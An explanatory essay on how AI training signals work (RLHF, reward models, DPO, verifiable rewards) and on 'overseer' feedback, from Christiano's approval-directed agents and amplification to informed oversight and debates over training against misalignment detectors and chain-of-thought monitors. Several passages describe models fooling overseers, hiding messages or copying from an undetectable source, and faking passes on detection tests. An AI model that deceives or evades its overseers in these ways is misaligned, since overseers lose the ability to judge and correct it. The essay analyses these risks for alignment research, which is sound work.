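# Overseer feedback and human feedback as training signals for AI

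## What is a training signal, and who can supply it?

Companies train AI models partly by having someone or something judge their outputs, then making similar outputs more or less likely. The judgement, which can be a score, label or comparison, is the training signal. "Human feedback" usually means that a person rated the outputs directly. "Overseer feedback" means that the signal came from whoever or whatever judges the outputs, such as a person working with AI tools, a team, or an AI applying rules that people wrote.

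These judgements are mostly used late in a model's training, in a stage called post-training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and at that stage it does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta that had not gone through post-training, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then a jumble of executive orders, deadlines and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one, and they generally find that easier than writing one themselves.

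### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers and to explain how it works, and the model produces two answers. Answer A sorts the list and returns the item in the middle position, with a clear and brief explanation. The function works for lists of odd length, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, when the median is 2.5. Answer B averages the two middle items when the length is even, so it gets both cases right, but its explanation rambles.

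The standard way to learn from such a pair is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy, a cycle that developers usually repeat.

Feedback begins with a judge who sees two answers, A and B, side by side and picks the better one. The judge may use a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even the eight-point scale to which answer was preferred. The judgment is relative, so B can be better than A and still be a poor answer, and a judge will sometimes have to choose between two wrong answers.

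Training generates far more outputs than any panel of judges could read, so developers fit a reward model, which is a model that predicts the judge's ratings and then scores outputs in the judge's place. They usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer with one that produces a single number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to verdicts. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

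P(judge prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))]

where P means probability and exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. With scores of 1 for A and 2 for B, the formula gives B a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Scores of 101 and 102 give 73% again, because only the gap matters. A reward score therefore has no natural zero and means nothing by itself.

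Fitting adjusts the reward model so that its scores better predict the judges' verdicts. For each recorded comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose B. If the judge chose A, the loss is 1.31, and the procedure shifts the reward model more strongly, towards A. Once fitted to a large set of comparisons (OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the template), the reward model can score answers that no judge has seen.

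The formula assumes that one number captures an answer's quality and, in its plain form, that all the judges share the same underlying preferences. These assumptions may not hold for language. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace the formula to the matching of players in games. They call its use in reward modelling common and successful, but say it is unclear why it carries over, especially since each answer is compared with so few others.

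The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Training adjusts those probabilities to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy's answer to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E is the average over many prompts and answers. π is the current policy, and π₀ is the starting model, usually a frozen copy from just before this stage. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. It is the average, over answers the policy produces, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer sets β, a positive number that controls how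 strongly drift is penalized.

To see what β does, suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, that the starting model produces A 80% of the time, and that A and B again score 1 and 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the general form of the objective's exact solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. B's probability rises from 20% to about 40% when β is 1, and to 97% when β is 0.2. Real training only approximates this solution, by sampling answers and adjusting the policy in small steps.

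Drift from the starting model causes problems for developers because the reward model only estimates the quality of answers. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. The policy may also start to produce kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparisons, so the reward model had little data to learn from in judging them. If training pushes hard enough, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, a failure called over-optimisation. Keeping the policy near the starting model limits the damage but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

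Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the judge's comparisons, which are still the training signal. One such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the exact solution for the optimal policy to give each response an implied score, based on the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. DPO then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy to fit the judge's choices.

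### Four ways to judge the same pair

In a direct human rating, a person reads the prompt and the two answers and decides which is better without AI help, usually in limited time. Companies often hire these raters through data vendors and give them long instructions. A hurried rater who tries the list 3, 1, 2 in their head gets 2 from both functions and picks A for its crisper explanation. The rating reflects the rater's taste and also the developer's, because the developer wrote the instructions. The developer's taste can also enter through hiring. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of choosing evaluators partly for their agreement with researchers' judgements. Users can also act as raters when a chatbot offers them two replies or a thumbs-up button.

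The same rater could also have help from a second AI model, which examines the answers and adds a note saying that A returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The rater checks the claim, finds it true and picks B. The rater still makes the decision, but with more evidence. Such help could be useful because people often miss errors on their own. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. But the assistant also affects what the rater notices. If it reports every bug but never mentions a muddled explanation, the rater will give more weight to correctness than to clarity, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't always tell from the data whether a rater had help, since some people who are paid for their own judgement hand the work to a chatbot without saying so.

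With an AI rater, no person judges the individual comparison. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model receives the prompt, the two answers and a principle from a written list, and outputs its choice. A newer variant replaces the general principle with a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. For the median question, a rubric might give five points for a correct result on lists of even length and two for an explanation that a beginner could follow. B would then win by five points to two, but swapping the weights would make A win by the same margin. So people's values enter mainly through the rules and their weights, and also through the choice of rater model, whose own training shapes how it applies them. Developers often have a model write the rubrics too, which makes people's influence less direct because they write only the instructions for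 rubric-writing. AI raters are attractive partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, and that of an AI preference at under a cent.

An automatic check needs no judge at the moment of scoring. For code, it is typically a set of unit tests, small programs that run the function on known inputs and compare the results with known outputs. One test checks that the function returns 2.5 for the input 1, 2, 3, 4. A fails and scores 0, while B passes and scores 1. The tests don't check the explanations, so these don't affect the scores. Whoever wrote the tests, perhaps months earlier, decided what counts as correct, and their values are reflected in what the tests cover. For an empty list, for example, the test writer can require an error message or a blank result, or leave the case out, and that choice affects what the policy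 learns.

Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It usually needs no reward model, since the check scores each answer directly. But if all the answers a policy samples for a problem pass, or all fail, they get the same score, so training can't favour one over another. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Lambert reports that many have also dropped the drift penalty in this kind of training, because a test is harder to exploit than a reward model. Liu and colleagues treat these checks as a complement to preference training, because the checks apply only where a program can verify an answer and even there capture a narrow part of what makes it good.

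### One procedure, several judges

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the judge. The fitting procedure takes a prompt, a winner and a loser, and it runs the same way whether the winner was chosen by a contractor, a contractor with an assistant, or a model using a rubric. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as a single substitution, in which the probability that an AI rater prefers one answer replaces the probability that a human does. An automatic check can also supply the comparison if the developer pairs a passing answer with a failing one and labels the passing one the winner. The name RLHF has therefore come to cover several sources of signal, though researchers disagree about whether it should.

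The same training procedure can produce different results when the judges change. Suppose that 60 of 100 unaided raters prefer answer A to answer B, but 90 of 100 raters with an assistant prefer B. A reward model fitted to the unaided verdicts would score A about 0.4 points above B, while one fitted to the assisted verdicts would score B about 2.2 points above A. Training the same policy with the same objective would then move it towards A, the faulty function, in the first case and away from it in the second. If the answers and the training method are held fixed, changing the judge can affect the policy only through the verdicts.

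Developers now mostly combine sources. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. NVIDIA has used both human comparisons from the vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models for its Nemotron models. Some studies that Lambert reviews found that it works best to send the hard cases to people and most of the rest to an AI rater.

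Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. It also says that post-training aims to make the model behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the values it wants the model to have. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users flag with the thumbs and feedback buttons, according to its *Training Data Summary* (2026). This permission is broad enough to cover learning from the text as well as from the rating.

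Several 2026 training recipes add a step between the judge and the final model. Developers first train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. While the final model trains, the specialists score its output word by word, so any verdicts that shaped the specialists reach it indirectly. Lambert says it is unknown exactly how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI raters.

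## What does "overseer" mean?

AI researchers were using the word "overseer", which covers both human and AI raters, years before these recipes existed. In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped to introduce RLHF, wrote an essay about AI systems that act on a person's approval instead of pursuing a goal. The essay, which also appeared as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes an AI agent named Arthur and a person named Hugh, whom Christiano calls the overseer. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

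### A rating after long thought

In Christiano's proposal, the human overseer, Hugh, may never rate anything. The AI agent, Arthur, acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say, and the imagined Hugh works under better conditions than a real rater. If an AI system could assign a probability to any sentence, Christiano would ask it something like this: if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to rate an action from 0 to 1, what number would he give? The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

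Arthur is supposed to follow a considered judgement, meaning what capable people would conclude with ample time, information and help. This differs from a quick rating. The hurried rater of the two median functions picked answer A, the faulty one. Given an afternoon, the same person would probably have tried a list of even length, found the fault and picked B.

Christiano limited the thinking time to a few hours because a person who thought about a question for a very long time might end up with different priorities or become convinced that the world is a simulation. A few hours at a desk are close enough to ordinary life that the person's values and beliefs should stay roughly the same.

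Even if Hugh is patient, his judgment limits what Arthur can do. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and some of those are bad. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits how well Arthur can do. Christiano's partial answer is to have Hugh judge smaller steps. For instance, Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, and those choices would then determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

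No real person could do that, so Arthur needs a way to predict Hugh's ratings. In the version closest to present-day training, Hugh rates some actions and Arthur learns from these examples to predict how he would rate other actions, as a reward model does in RLHF. Christiano was uneasy about this version in 2014 and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high, though he later thought it could work for systems that learn almost everything from data.

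*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a defence of the basic idea by someone who doubts Christiano's methods for building it, explains why a learned substitute for Hugh is hard to avoid. A person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful amount of AI work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The substitute may drift away from the person it imitates, and even a faithful one shares that person's gaps in knowledge. If an AI inventing new nanotechnology considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never heard of, an imitation of the supervisor can't evaluate the plan either.

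### Hugh asks Arthur for help

Christiano proposed getting around the limit by making the overseer more capable as the agent improves. Later in December 2014, he suggested that Hugh consult Arthur while judging Arthur. Arthur's advice is itself an action, so Hugh can rate that too, again with Arthur's help. In theory this regress never ends, but in training it is spread out over time, because developers ask the real Hugh to rate only a sample of Arthur's actions and use his ratings to train a model of his judgement.

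In the first round Arthur has learned nothing and its advice is useless, so Hugh works alone. Suppose he has an hour to rate each short Python function, and also rates Arthur's attempts to find faults in them. An hour is enough to do this properly. Training on his ratings produces Arthur 1, which writes correct short functions and can usually find an input that breaks a faulty one.

In the second round, Arthur 1 proposes a program with fifty such functions. Hugh doesn't have fifty hours to check them, so he gives the functions to copies of Arthur 1, asks for inputs that break them, and runs those inputs himself. He spends his own time checking whether the parts fit together. His rating now reflects faults he would have missed alone, and training on ratings like it produces Arthur 2, which writes better large programs and can advise Hugh on something even larger.

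Christiano expected this to continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limited the agent. According to the essay on Arbital, this requires each overseer to approve of becoming a more powerful one and to recognise which changes are improvements. These are demanding requirements. For example, if Hugh never tried an empty list in the first round, Arthur 1 had no reason to learn about faults of that kind. In the second round, Hugh may take the lack of any report as a sign that all fifty functions are sound. Arthur 2 then inherits Hugh's original omission, and Hugh has less reason to suspect it than he did when he worked alone.

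By this point "the overseer" means Hugh and Arthur 1 together, and a round later it will mean Hugh and Arthur 2. Christiano accepts that the overseer changes in this way. He wants its values to stay the same while it grows wiser and better informed.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives the combination a symbol. If H is a human and M is a model, Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. "Amp" stands for amplification. A developer can use it to train the next model in two ways:

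- Imitation: train the next model to give the answer that Amp(M) would give.
- Approval: train the next model to give the answer that Amp(M) would rate most highly.

The approval version is closer to the arrangement between Arthur and Hugh. If imitation worked perfectly and went on forever, the result would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The approval version leads to a tree in which people alternate with models that try to win their approval. Hubinger finds it much harder to guarantee that this second tree is safe, since a model can win approval by fooling H. But the approval version might be more capable, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had themselves.

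Hubinger adds in a footnote that M can take the place of the human, H, for a fixed fraction of the questions, or more often when M is confident, and regards the resulting procedure as effectively the same. This seems right only as far as M's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If M is confident but wrong about some kind of question, H will rarely see questions of that kind. Even if an overseer is defined as including a human, then, a given verdict may come from the model alone.

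### What the overseer has to predict

Hugh is one person, but the overseer can also be a group. In later writing on reward design, Christiano put himself in the overseer's position and said that readers could imagine the user in that role or, more realistically, a team of engineers and researchers who write a reward function to express the user's preferences.

This overseer must predict what an action will lead to and judge how good that outcome would be. An AI system might do the most good by advancing basic science that improves cancer treatment decades later, but no developer can run a training episode for forty years to see the result. It helps to watch the action's short-term effects before scoring it. However, the reward is a single number, so nobody can tell from a low score whether the overseer expected a bad outcome or expected a good one and undervalued it.

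Forecasts of this kind are noisy, which is one reason to ask for comparisons. If we estimated how happy Alice will be in a year with and without a cup of coffee now, then subtracted, the errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. Christiano suggests asking directly how much better one action is than the other. He writes the answer as C(a, a′), with C(a′, a) = −C(a, a′), so swapping the actions only changes the sign. The hope is that the error in this judgement shrinks as the actions become more similar.

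The choice of rating scale can matter as much as the forecast. In an example from the Arbital essay, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact better and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

Suppose Hugh changes his ratings. A safe crossing still gets 1, and so does staying off a bridge that would have collapsed. Staying off a safe bridge gets 0.995, and driving onto a collapsing bridge gets 0. The expected rating for driving is still 0.99, but the expected rating for staying is now just over 0.995, so Arthur stays. Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to give a high rating only if Arthur crosses knowing the bridge is safe, which requires Hugh to find out what Arthur knew.

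### Judging without knowing what the policy knew

Christiano's standard example of this difficulty is a painting. Someone asks an agent for an original painting, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. An overseer much smarter than the agent might still rate it highly, because the agent needs to look at only one other painting, while the overseer would have to compare the result with every painting the agent might have used to detect the copying.

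The missing fact is easy to supply if the agent looked up the source while it worked, because the developers can show the overseer what it looked at. If the agent memorised the source during training, the information is somewhere in its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts), and there is no record to consult. Developers could train the agent to explain its choices, but the explanation "I copied this one" would lower its rating, so training it to get high ratings would discourage it from giving that explanation.

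Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A weaker agent A produces an output y, whose true value is U(y). A stronger agent B oversees A and gives it the reward B(y). This works if B(y) estimates U(y) so well that A has no information that would improve the estimate, because A then gains nothing by aiming at the reward instead of the true value. B can therefore lack a great deal of information, as long as A lacks it too.

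Being smarter than an AI, A, doesn't guarantee that an overseer, B, can evaluate A's work. Suppose A solves a sudoku with many possible solutions and hands in only part of its grid. B can also solve the puzzle, but will probably reach a different solution and can't tell whether A's fragment belongs to a correct one. Or suppose B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect them. B has to give every cat picture the same score, so A has no incentive to leave the messages out.

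A comment on the Arbital page points out that A can easily fix the sudoku case by showing the rest of its solution. The cat pictures are harder because a short proof can show that a picture is not clean but cannot show that it is, and A has no reason to offer such a proof. Most real outputs have points for and against them, so the overseer needs some way to draw out the points against them.

Overcoming this problem became known as "informed oversight". Taylor and colleagues (2016) listed it among eight machine learning research topics and described it as training a system to take actions that help "an intelligent overseer, such as a human" to assess its performance accurately. The words "such as" imply that the overseer need not be human.

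Google DeepMind has made informed oversight central to its plans for highly capable AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for it. The overseers must know everything that the AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and they must always correctly endorse those outputs. "Knew" here covers any information within the system, including a bias that the system can't describe but that researchers could detect by examining its internal activity.

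According to Shah and colleagues, meeting both conditions would rule out misalignment, by which they mean harm that comes from reasons within the system. It wouldn't rule out honest mistakes, such as designing a compound with destructive properties that nothing in the system's training had revealed, or joking about death with a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral. An overseer who knew only what the system knew would have approved both actions.

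Because these conditions are so demanding, the DeepMind researchers adopt the weaker goal of informed oversight of a single input and its output. They call research towards this goal amplified oversight, while others call it scalable oversight. The aim is for a person's feedback on that input and output to be as good as it would be if they understood all of the system's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

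The goal is weaker only in scope. For the one pair, it requires as much knowledge as before and more reflection than Christiano did, who stopped at a few hours because he feared what longer thought might do to Hugh. It doesn't cover how the policy behaves on inputs that nobody has judged, which the DeepMind researchers treat as a separate problem.

Shah and colleagues illustrate one approach to this goal with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the clients want. A second AI system, trained to find flaws, could point to a few suspect lines, and a person could quickly judge whether they are flawed. This works when the system can point to its reasons. Some outputs depend on statistical patterns that no short explanation captures, and Shah and colleagues say that a good method would have to deal with those as well.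 They generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring so that human values continue to guide the process, but they call the form of that involvement an open question. Experiments on whether AI help of this kind makes people better judges have had mixed results.

### A role, information and ability

The word "overseer" implies a certain role, amount of information and level of ability, but a judge can have any one of these without the others.

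*Internal target information for AI oversight* defines the overseer as the system responsible for overseeing an agent during training and deployment, and able to shut the agent down or change it through further training. The definition requires no particular skill, and the overseer need not be a person. In training, whoever or whatever gives the verdicts is the overseer, even if the verdicts are careless.

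Information is what the judge knows about the output and how the policy arrived at it. An art historian who sees only the finished painting may have the role and plenty of ability, but doesn't know how the painting was made. More ability doesn't always make up for missing information. Hubinger warns that a deceptive model might hide its deception even from an overseer stronger than itself, because deception could be easier to hide than to find.

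Ability is what the judge can work out from that information with the time and tools available. A beginner could read a complete and honest record of how a policy wrote a difficult program and still be unable to tell whether the program works. Access to M gives H more ability in Amp(M), but it gives H more information about the policy only if M reveals something that H couldn't otherwise see. The bug-finding assistant from the median example increased only its rater's ability, since it had no access to how the policy produced either answer.

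An unaided rater has the role of an overseer but may not know how the policy produced its answers or have enough time to check them. The contractor who picked answer A, for example, knew nothing about how the policy had written the two functions and had too little time to test them properly.

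## Is feedback from any overseer still "human feedback"?

In mid-December 2022, people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites about AI safety, were arguing over whether RLHF was a promising way to make powerful AI safe. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) that they kept running several questions together. He began by separating two meanings of "RLHF".

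In the narrow sense of RLHF, unaided people rate the model's outputs. Shlegeris describes building a powerful system this way as the baseline where developers hardly tried, since unaided people often can't tell whether an action is good. He doubts that many alignment researchers seriously propose it. In the broad sense, developers pretrain a model and then fine-tune it on "some overseer's evaluations of its actions". He expects good plans to include this, preferably with people who have help from AI and software. But he wouldn't call broad RLHF an alignment plan any more than he would backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a network's weights.

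Shlegeris asks in passing whether it's unreasonable to stretch the name "RLHF" to cover any overseer, and says he doesn't much care. In his experience, people already used the name whether or not the overseer was an unaided human. Textbook definitions can be stricter. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, lists collecting human preference data as a required step.

Under the broad definition, the human can have almost no role. A researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, described a process much like the one in which Hugh relies more and more on Arthur's help. By the end, the human's role would be "kind of minimal", and several copies of the current AI would together act as the overseer. The term "human feedback" might describe how that process started, but it doesn't specify who gives the verdicts.

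David Dalrymple, a category theorist who posts as davidad, disagreed with Shlegeris in the comments (his side is collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum). He thought it was obvious that narrow RLHF, which relies on unaided ratings, won't be enough, and that something in the broad class will be useful. The disputed question was whether to expect much from research that uses RLHF as a building block, for example by having AI systems help oversee other AI systems. Shlegeris had said yes without arguing for it directly, and Dalrymple worried that readers would trust this answer because the easier ones came with careful reasoning. Shlegeris replied that he hadn't meant to give that impression, and that some people do dispute the easier answers.

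### From overseers to any reward at all

In his post, Shlegeris also considers an objection to the whole class. If developers train a model on an overseer's evaluations, they select for models that look aligned, so any misalignment that survives will be hard to detect. Shlegeris shares this concern but says he knows of no compelling alternative, because training a model on a reward signal "is basically all of machine learning".

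Dalrymple pointed out that the subject had changed twice. People were worried about human feedback, Shlegeris had put the question in terms of overseer feedback, and his answer was about any reward signal.

This criticism is fair because some reward signals, such as the unit tests for the median function, involve no overseer when the scoring happens. Developers might therefore be able to do without overseers even if they can't do without reward signals.

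Dalrymple also questioned whether all machine learning trains on a reward in the relevant sense. His example was next-word prediction, the method of pretraining. Its loss function is a little like a reward, but it scores the model on how well it predicts each word of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, and a score at the end makes all the choices that led to it more or less likely. Training can therefore reinforce an opening sentence because it set up an ending that impressed the judge. Shlegeris's remark applies to all machine learning only if every loss function counts as a reward signal, and in that case it doesn't follow that developers must train for a judge's approval.

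Shlegeris himself distinguishes between reward signals earlier in the post. He suggests that training on automated rewards, such as a curriculum of maths problems, and hoping for an aligned model might be worse than using unaided human ratings.

Robert Kirk, another commenter, thought that Dalrymple's objection made little difference. He argued that even if Shlegeris had written that he knew of no alternative to human or overseer feedback, Dalrymple hadn't yet supplied one. And if Dalrymple's solution was to give human overseers AI help, it didn't really differ from what Shlegeris was saying. Kirk is right about AI help, because the broad definition includes assisted people. But Dalrymple could be right that the argument had a gap without having an alternative, and the one he later described didn't rely on assisted overseers.

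Shlegeris conceded that he had conflated overseer feedback with any reward signal, and said he had wondered while writing whether this would be a problem. He didn't think the conflation affected the situation much. He agreed that it was reasonable to ask him to justify that view, but he didn't do so in his reply.

His claim is easier to defend if it is limited to tasks with no right answer, where automatic checks don't work. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the example of asking which of two poems is better, which someone or something has to judge. A developer who gives up overseers has few other ways to reward quality on such tasks, so Shlegeris's conflation does little harm. It does more harm for code and mathematics, where developers now do much of their training with automatic checks.

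### Clicks and long deliberation

Further down the thread, commenters brought up an experiment that had compared a "proxy" reward model with a "gold" one. Dalrymple answered that RLHF involves at least three different reward functions:

- **The learned scorer:** the network that estimates how good an answer is.
- **The clicks:** the process by which people actually press thumbs up or thumbs down.
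- **Long deliberation:** what a whole research group would conclude about this one answer, with unlimited time and assistance.

He thought the experiment was about how well the learned scorer matches the clicks, but he was more worried about how well the clicks match long deliberation.

The median example shows why these need separate attention. A reward model can predict quite accurately how many hurried raters will pick the faulty function. A research group would run both functions and almost certainly prefer the other one. A million more hurried ratings would make the prediction more precise, but they wouldn't bring the raters' choices closer to the group's.

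A better overseer, such as a rater with a bug-finding assistant, can bring raters' clicks closer to the verdict a research group would reach after long deliberation. Assisted verdicts are still the same kind of feedback as ordinary clicks, because real people give them and training can use them. The research group's verdict is hypothetical, like Hugh's in Christiano's proposal.

Human ratings can also be improved without AI help. Shlegeris imagines a training method so efficient that it needs only thousands of labels and critiques from a highly skilled team, instead of millions of ordinary ones. One commenter argued that experts with plenty of time might then supervise a model at least as well as lay people under time pressure who go through several rounds of AI-assisted oversight. An unaided rating could then be closer to considered judgement than an assisted one, so we can't tell how good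 a judgement is from the label "direct human rating".

### Keeping one judge out of training

Dalrymple's main argument applies whoever the judge is. He wanted to keep the score that training tries to raise somewhat separate from the human judgement of whether the result looks good, and he compared this to testing a financial model. An analyst who tunes a trading rule on twenty years of prices can end up fitting the accidents of those years, so careful analysts hold back some of the data for testing. Dalrymple thought giving the training process free access to the final judge would make the same kind of overfitting much more likely.

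MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, later worked through a similar argument with numbers. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which would produce a misaligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a tiny change to a misaligned model that fails the test would let it pass.

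If the developer trains models to pass the test, the misaligned ones will probably change just enough to pass. A model that passes then has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before. If the developer instead uses the test only after training and discards every model that fails, 9 of the 10 aligned models in a typical hundred will pass, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, but the developer has to discard 82 of every hundred.

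The benefit shrinks quickly if fewer models are aligned to begin with. MacDermott notes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that saving the test isn't always the better choice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model which passes is aligned are

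odds(aligned given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass given aligned) / P(pass given misaligned)

In MacDermott's example this is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test can make it worthless as a check, which lowers the fraction on the right to 1. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, which is better than saving the test. The reply suggests this could happen if the training shapes a model's values early, before the model can fake a pass. It adds that a developer who can afford only one training run can't keep discarding failures anyway.

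The argument continued in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), where CoT stands for the chain of thought that a model writes before answering. The post quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who says, much as Shlegeris does, that all training pushes the model towards some proxy for the behaviour developers want. It also quotes a reply from Bronson Schoen, who says that the crucial thing is to have a detector that training hasn't used. The post recommends using some judges for training and saving others for evaluation, and choosing them so that they don't all fail in the same cases.

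Kirk asked how anyone could maintain the distance that Dalrymple wanted. One way would be to train on the verdicts of assisted contractors and let a separate panel of experts decide whether to release the model, without ever training on the panel's verdicts. This uses overseers throughout, so it fits within Shlegeris's broad class, and it meets part of Dalrymple's concern. However, the policy learns nothing from the panel, which is probably the better judge. The panel also gives little protection if it shares the contractors' blind spots. For example, if neither group thinks to try an empty list, both will miss the fault. And if developers keep changing the training until the panel approves, they gradually fit the model to the panel as well, though MacDermott says this kind of overfitting is much less of a problem in practice.

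### Judging the goal instead of the answers

Dalrymple's alternative was to take human approval out of the reward. Developers would build a predictive simulation of the real world, write a formal goal that people can understand, and train a policy to achieve it in the simulation. People would review what happened there and write a better goal if they didn't like it. Training would reward the policy for meeting the goal as written, so it wouldn't directly push the policy to mislead the people watching.

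In the solar industry, for example, the goal might specify where panels should go and what the robots installing them mustn't damage. A program could check whether the policy met each condition in the simulation. This reward signal doesn't require an overseer of the policy's outputs, so Shlegeris's answer left something out. It is harder to say whether this is a compelling alternative, and Dalrymple declined to argue in that thread that it would be competitive or tractable.

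Kirk objected that the method doesn't seem very useful if the formal goals leave out most of what people care about. If the goals include it, somebody has to work out how to write it all down, which is much of the original problem. He also argued that people would still be searching for goals whose results look good to them, so some pressure to look good would remain, though he agreed that it would be weaker. He thought the extra distance could be a drawback if it made it harder to get models to do what people want.

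In later comments Dalrymple accepted that the goals would be limited but argued that they could still be useful. His example was robots that would install solar panels without harming animals or making irreversible changes to existing structures, and would talk to people only through a highly structured script. Several people would review and approve the formal requirements, and automated testers would look for gaps in them. He put the chance that his research programme would work in time at only about 30%, and thought the most likely failure was a system that did nothing.

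Joe Collman, another commenter, wasn't convinced that a system could meet such requirements and still be safe. Most ways of avoiding catastrophe as the specification defines it might be very bad in ways the specification doesn't mention. He also doubted that a system could be free to help in ways nobody had considered but unable to do harm in such ways. Under Dalrymple's proposal, people apply their judgement to the specification instead of the answers. They can take their time over it, but any mistake they make there affects everything the policy learns.

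### Judging text that the policy didn't write

Another commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested having the judge score pretraining text, or text from people or a weaker model, instead of the policy's own outputs. A very capable policy then could not persuade the judge to give it a high score. The commenter expected this to require more feedback, because less of it would concern the kind of text the policy produces.

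In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this on small language models with 124 million parameters. In the method that worked best, automatic scorers labelled each sentence of the pretraining text as good or bad, and the model learned to predict the text together with its labels. To generate text, the researchers then prompted the model with the "good" label. The labelled version ended at 0.0011 on a measure of toxic output, about thirteen times lower than the 0.0141 from ordinary pretraining. Using labels throughout pretraining also worked better than adding them only for the last half or tenth of the run.

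The researchers compared their method with this kind of fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that the method beats RLHF. They think it would probably need more data than RLHF to produce an assistant fit for release, but could reduce how much RLHF is needed afterwards.

Korbak and colleagues use "human preferences" broadly in their title. One of their three experiments scored Python code with an automated style checker. People wrote the style guide, but no person compared the pieces of code. Korbak and colleagues say that people could give better scores with AI help, for instance after hearing two AI systems debate. Developers can therefore choose the judge separately from the material being judged. If experts scored every sentence of the pretraining text by hand, the feedback would be entirely human, but it would not meet even Shlegeris's broad definition of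 RLHF, which requires evaluations of the model's own actions.

### What debate has in common with a thumbs-up

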